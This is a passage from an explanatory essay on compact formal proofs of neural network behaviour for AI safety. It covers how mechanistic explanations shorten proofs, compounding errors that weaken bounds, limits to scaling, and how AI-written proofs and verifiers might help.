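An explanation of how the network works can reduce this number. Suppose the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A program can then check that the larger number in each pair gets enough attention, and that the network copies each number correctly. Each check takes about 64² = 4,096 comparisons, whatever the value of K.

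Shorter proofs tend to give weaker bounds, because they must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. For example, suppose the correct answer leads by 5 points and there are 100 unexplained effects, each of which can change the lead by 0.1. If their directions are random, the effects typically change the lead by about 1 in total. A proof that does not examine them individually must allow for a change of 10, so it cannot show that the answer is correct. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors and consider it a key obstacle.

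A more faithful explanation allows a tighter bound for a proof of similar length, and the bound shows how much of the network's performance the explanation accounts for. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using the method to judge explanations.

Gross and colleagues could not substantially shorten the part of the proof about how tokens affect the output once the network attends to them. They suggest future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases. That could make larger networks manageable, but it would give up the protection against rare failures that makes a proof useful for safety. Language models also have many layers and do far more varied tasks, so it is unclear how much of the method would work for them.

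### What AI-written proofs could change

AI systems are already reducing the work that proofs and verifiers require. Examples are the verifier Vibecheck and the Lean translation of the theorem about two hidden layers. *Spec2Weights* cites a November 2026 blog post in which Takehi and colleagues report that language models can read and write the weights of neural networks directly. If the models become good at this, they might also find the explanations that compact proofs need.

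Making proofs easier to produce would help most where a short proof exists but nobody has had time to write it, which is probably the case for much ordinary software. It would also make shields and proofs of individual outputs more practical, because a model could prove many more actions safe before taking them.

Every proof about a large network as a whole may be extremely long. The complexity results apply to any algorithm, including an AI system, so better provers cannot remove the worst case, though they could still find useful structure in particular networks. If a policy is unsafe, a sound prover can at most find the failure.

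Writing proofs also cannot show that a world model is accurate, which requires measuring the real environment. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm and check that the formal specification expresses that decision. An AI system can draft the specification, but if it also writes the policy and the proof, Lean may be able to detect every error except those in the specification.
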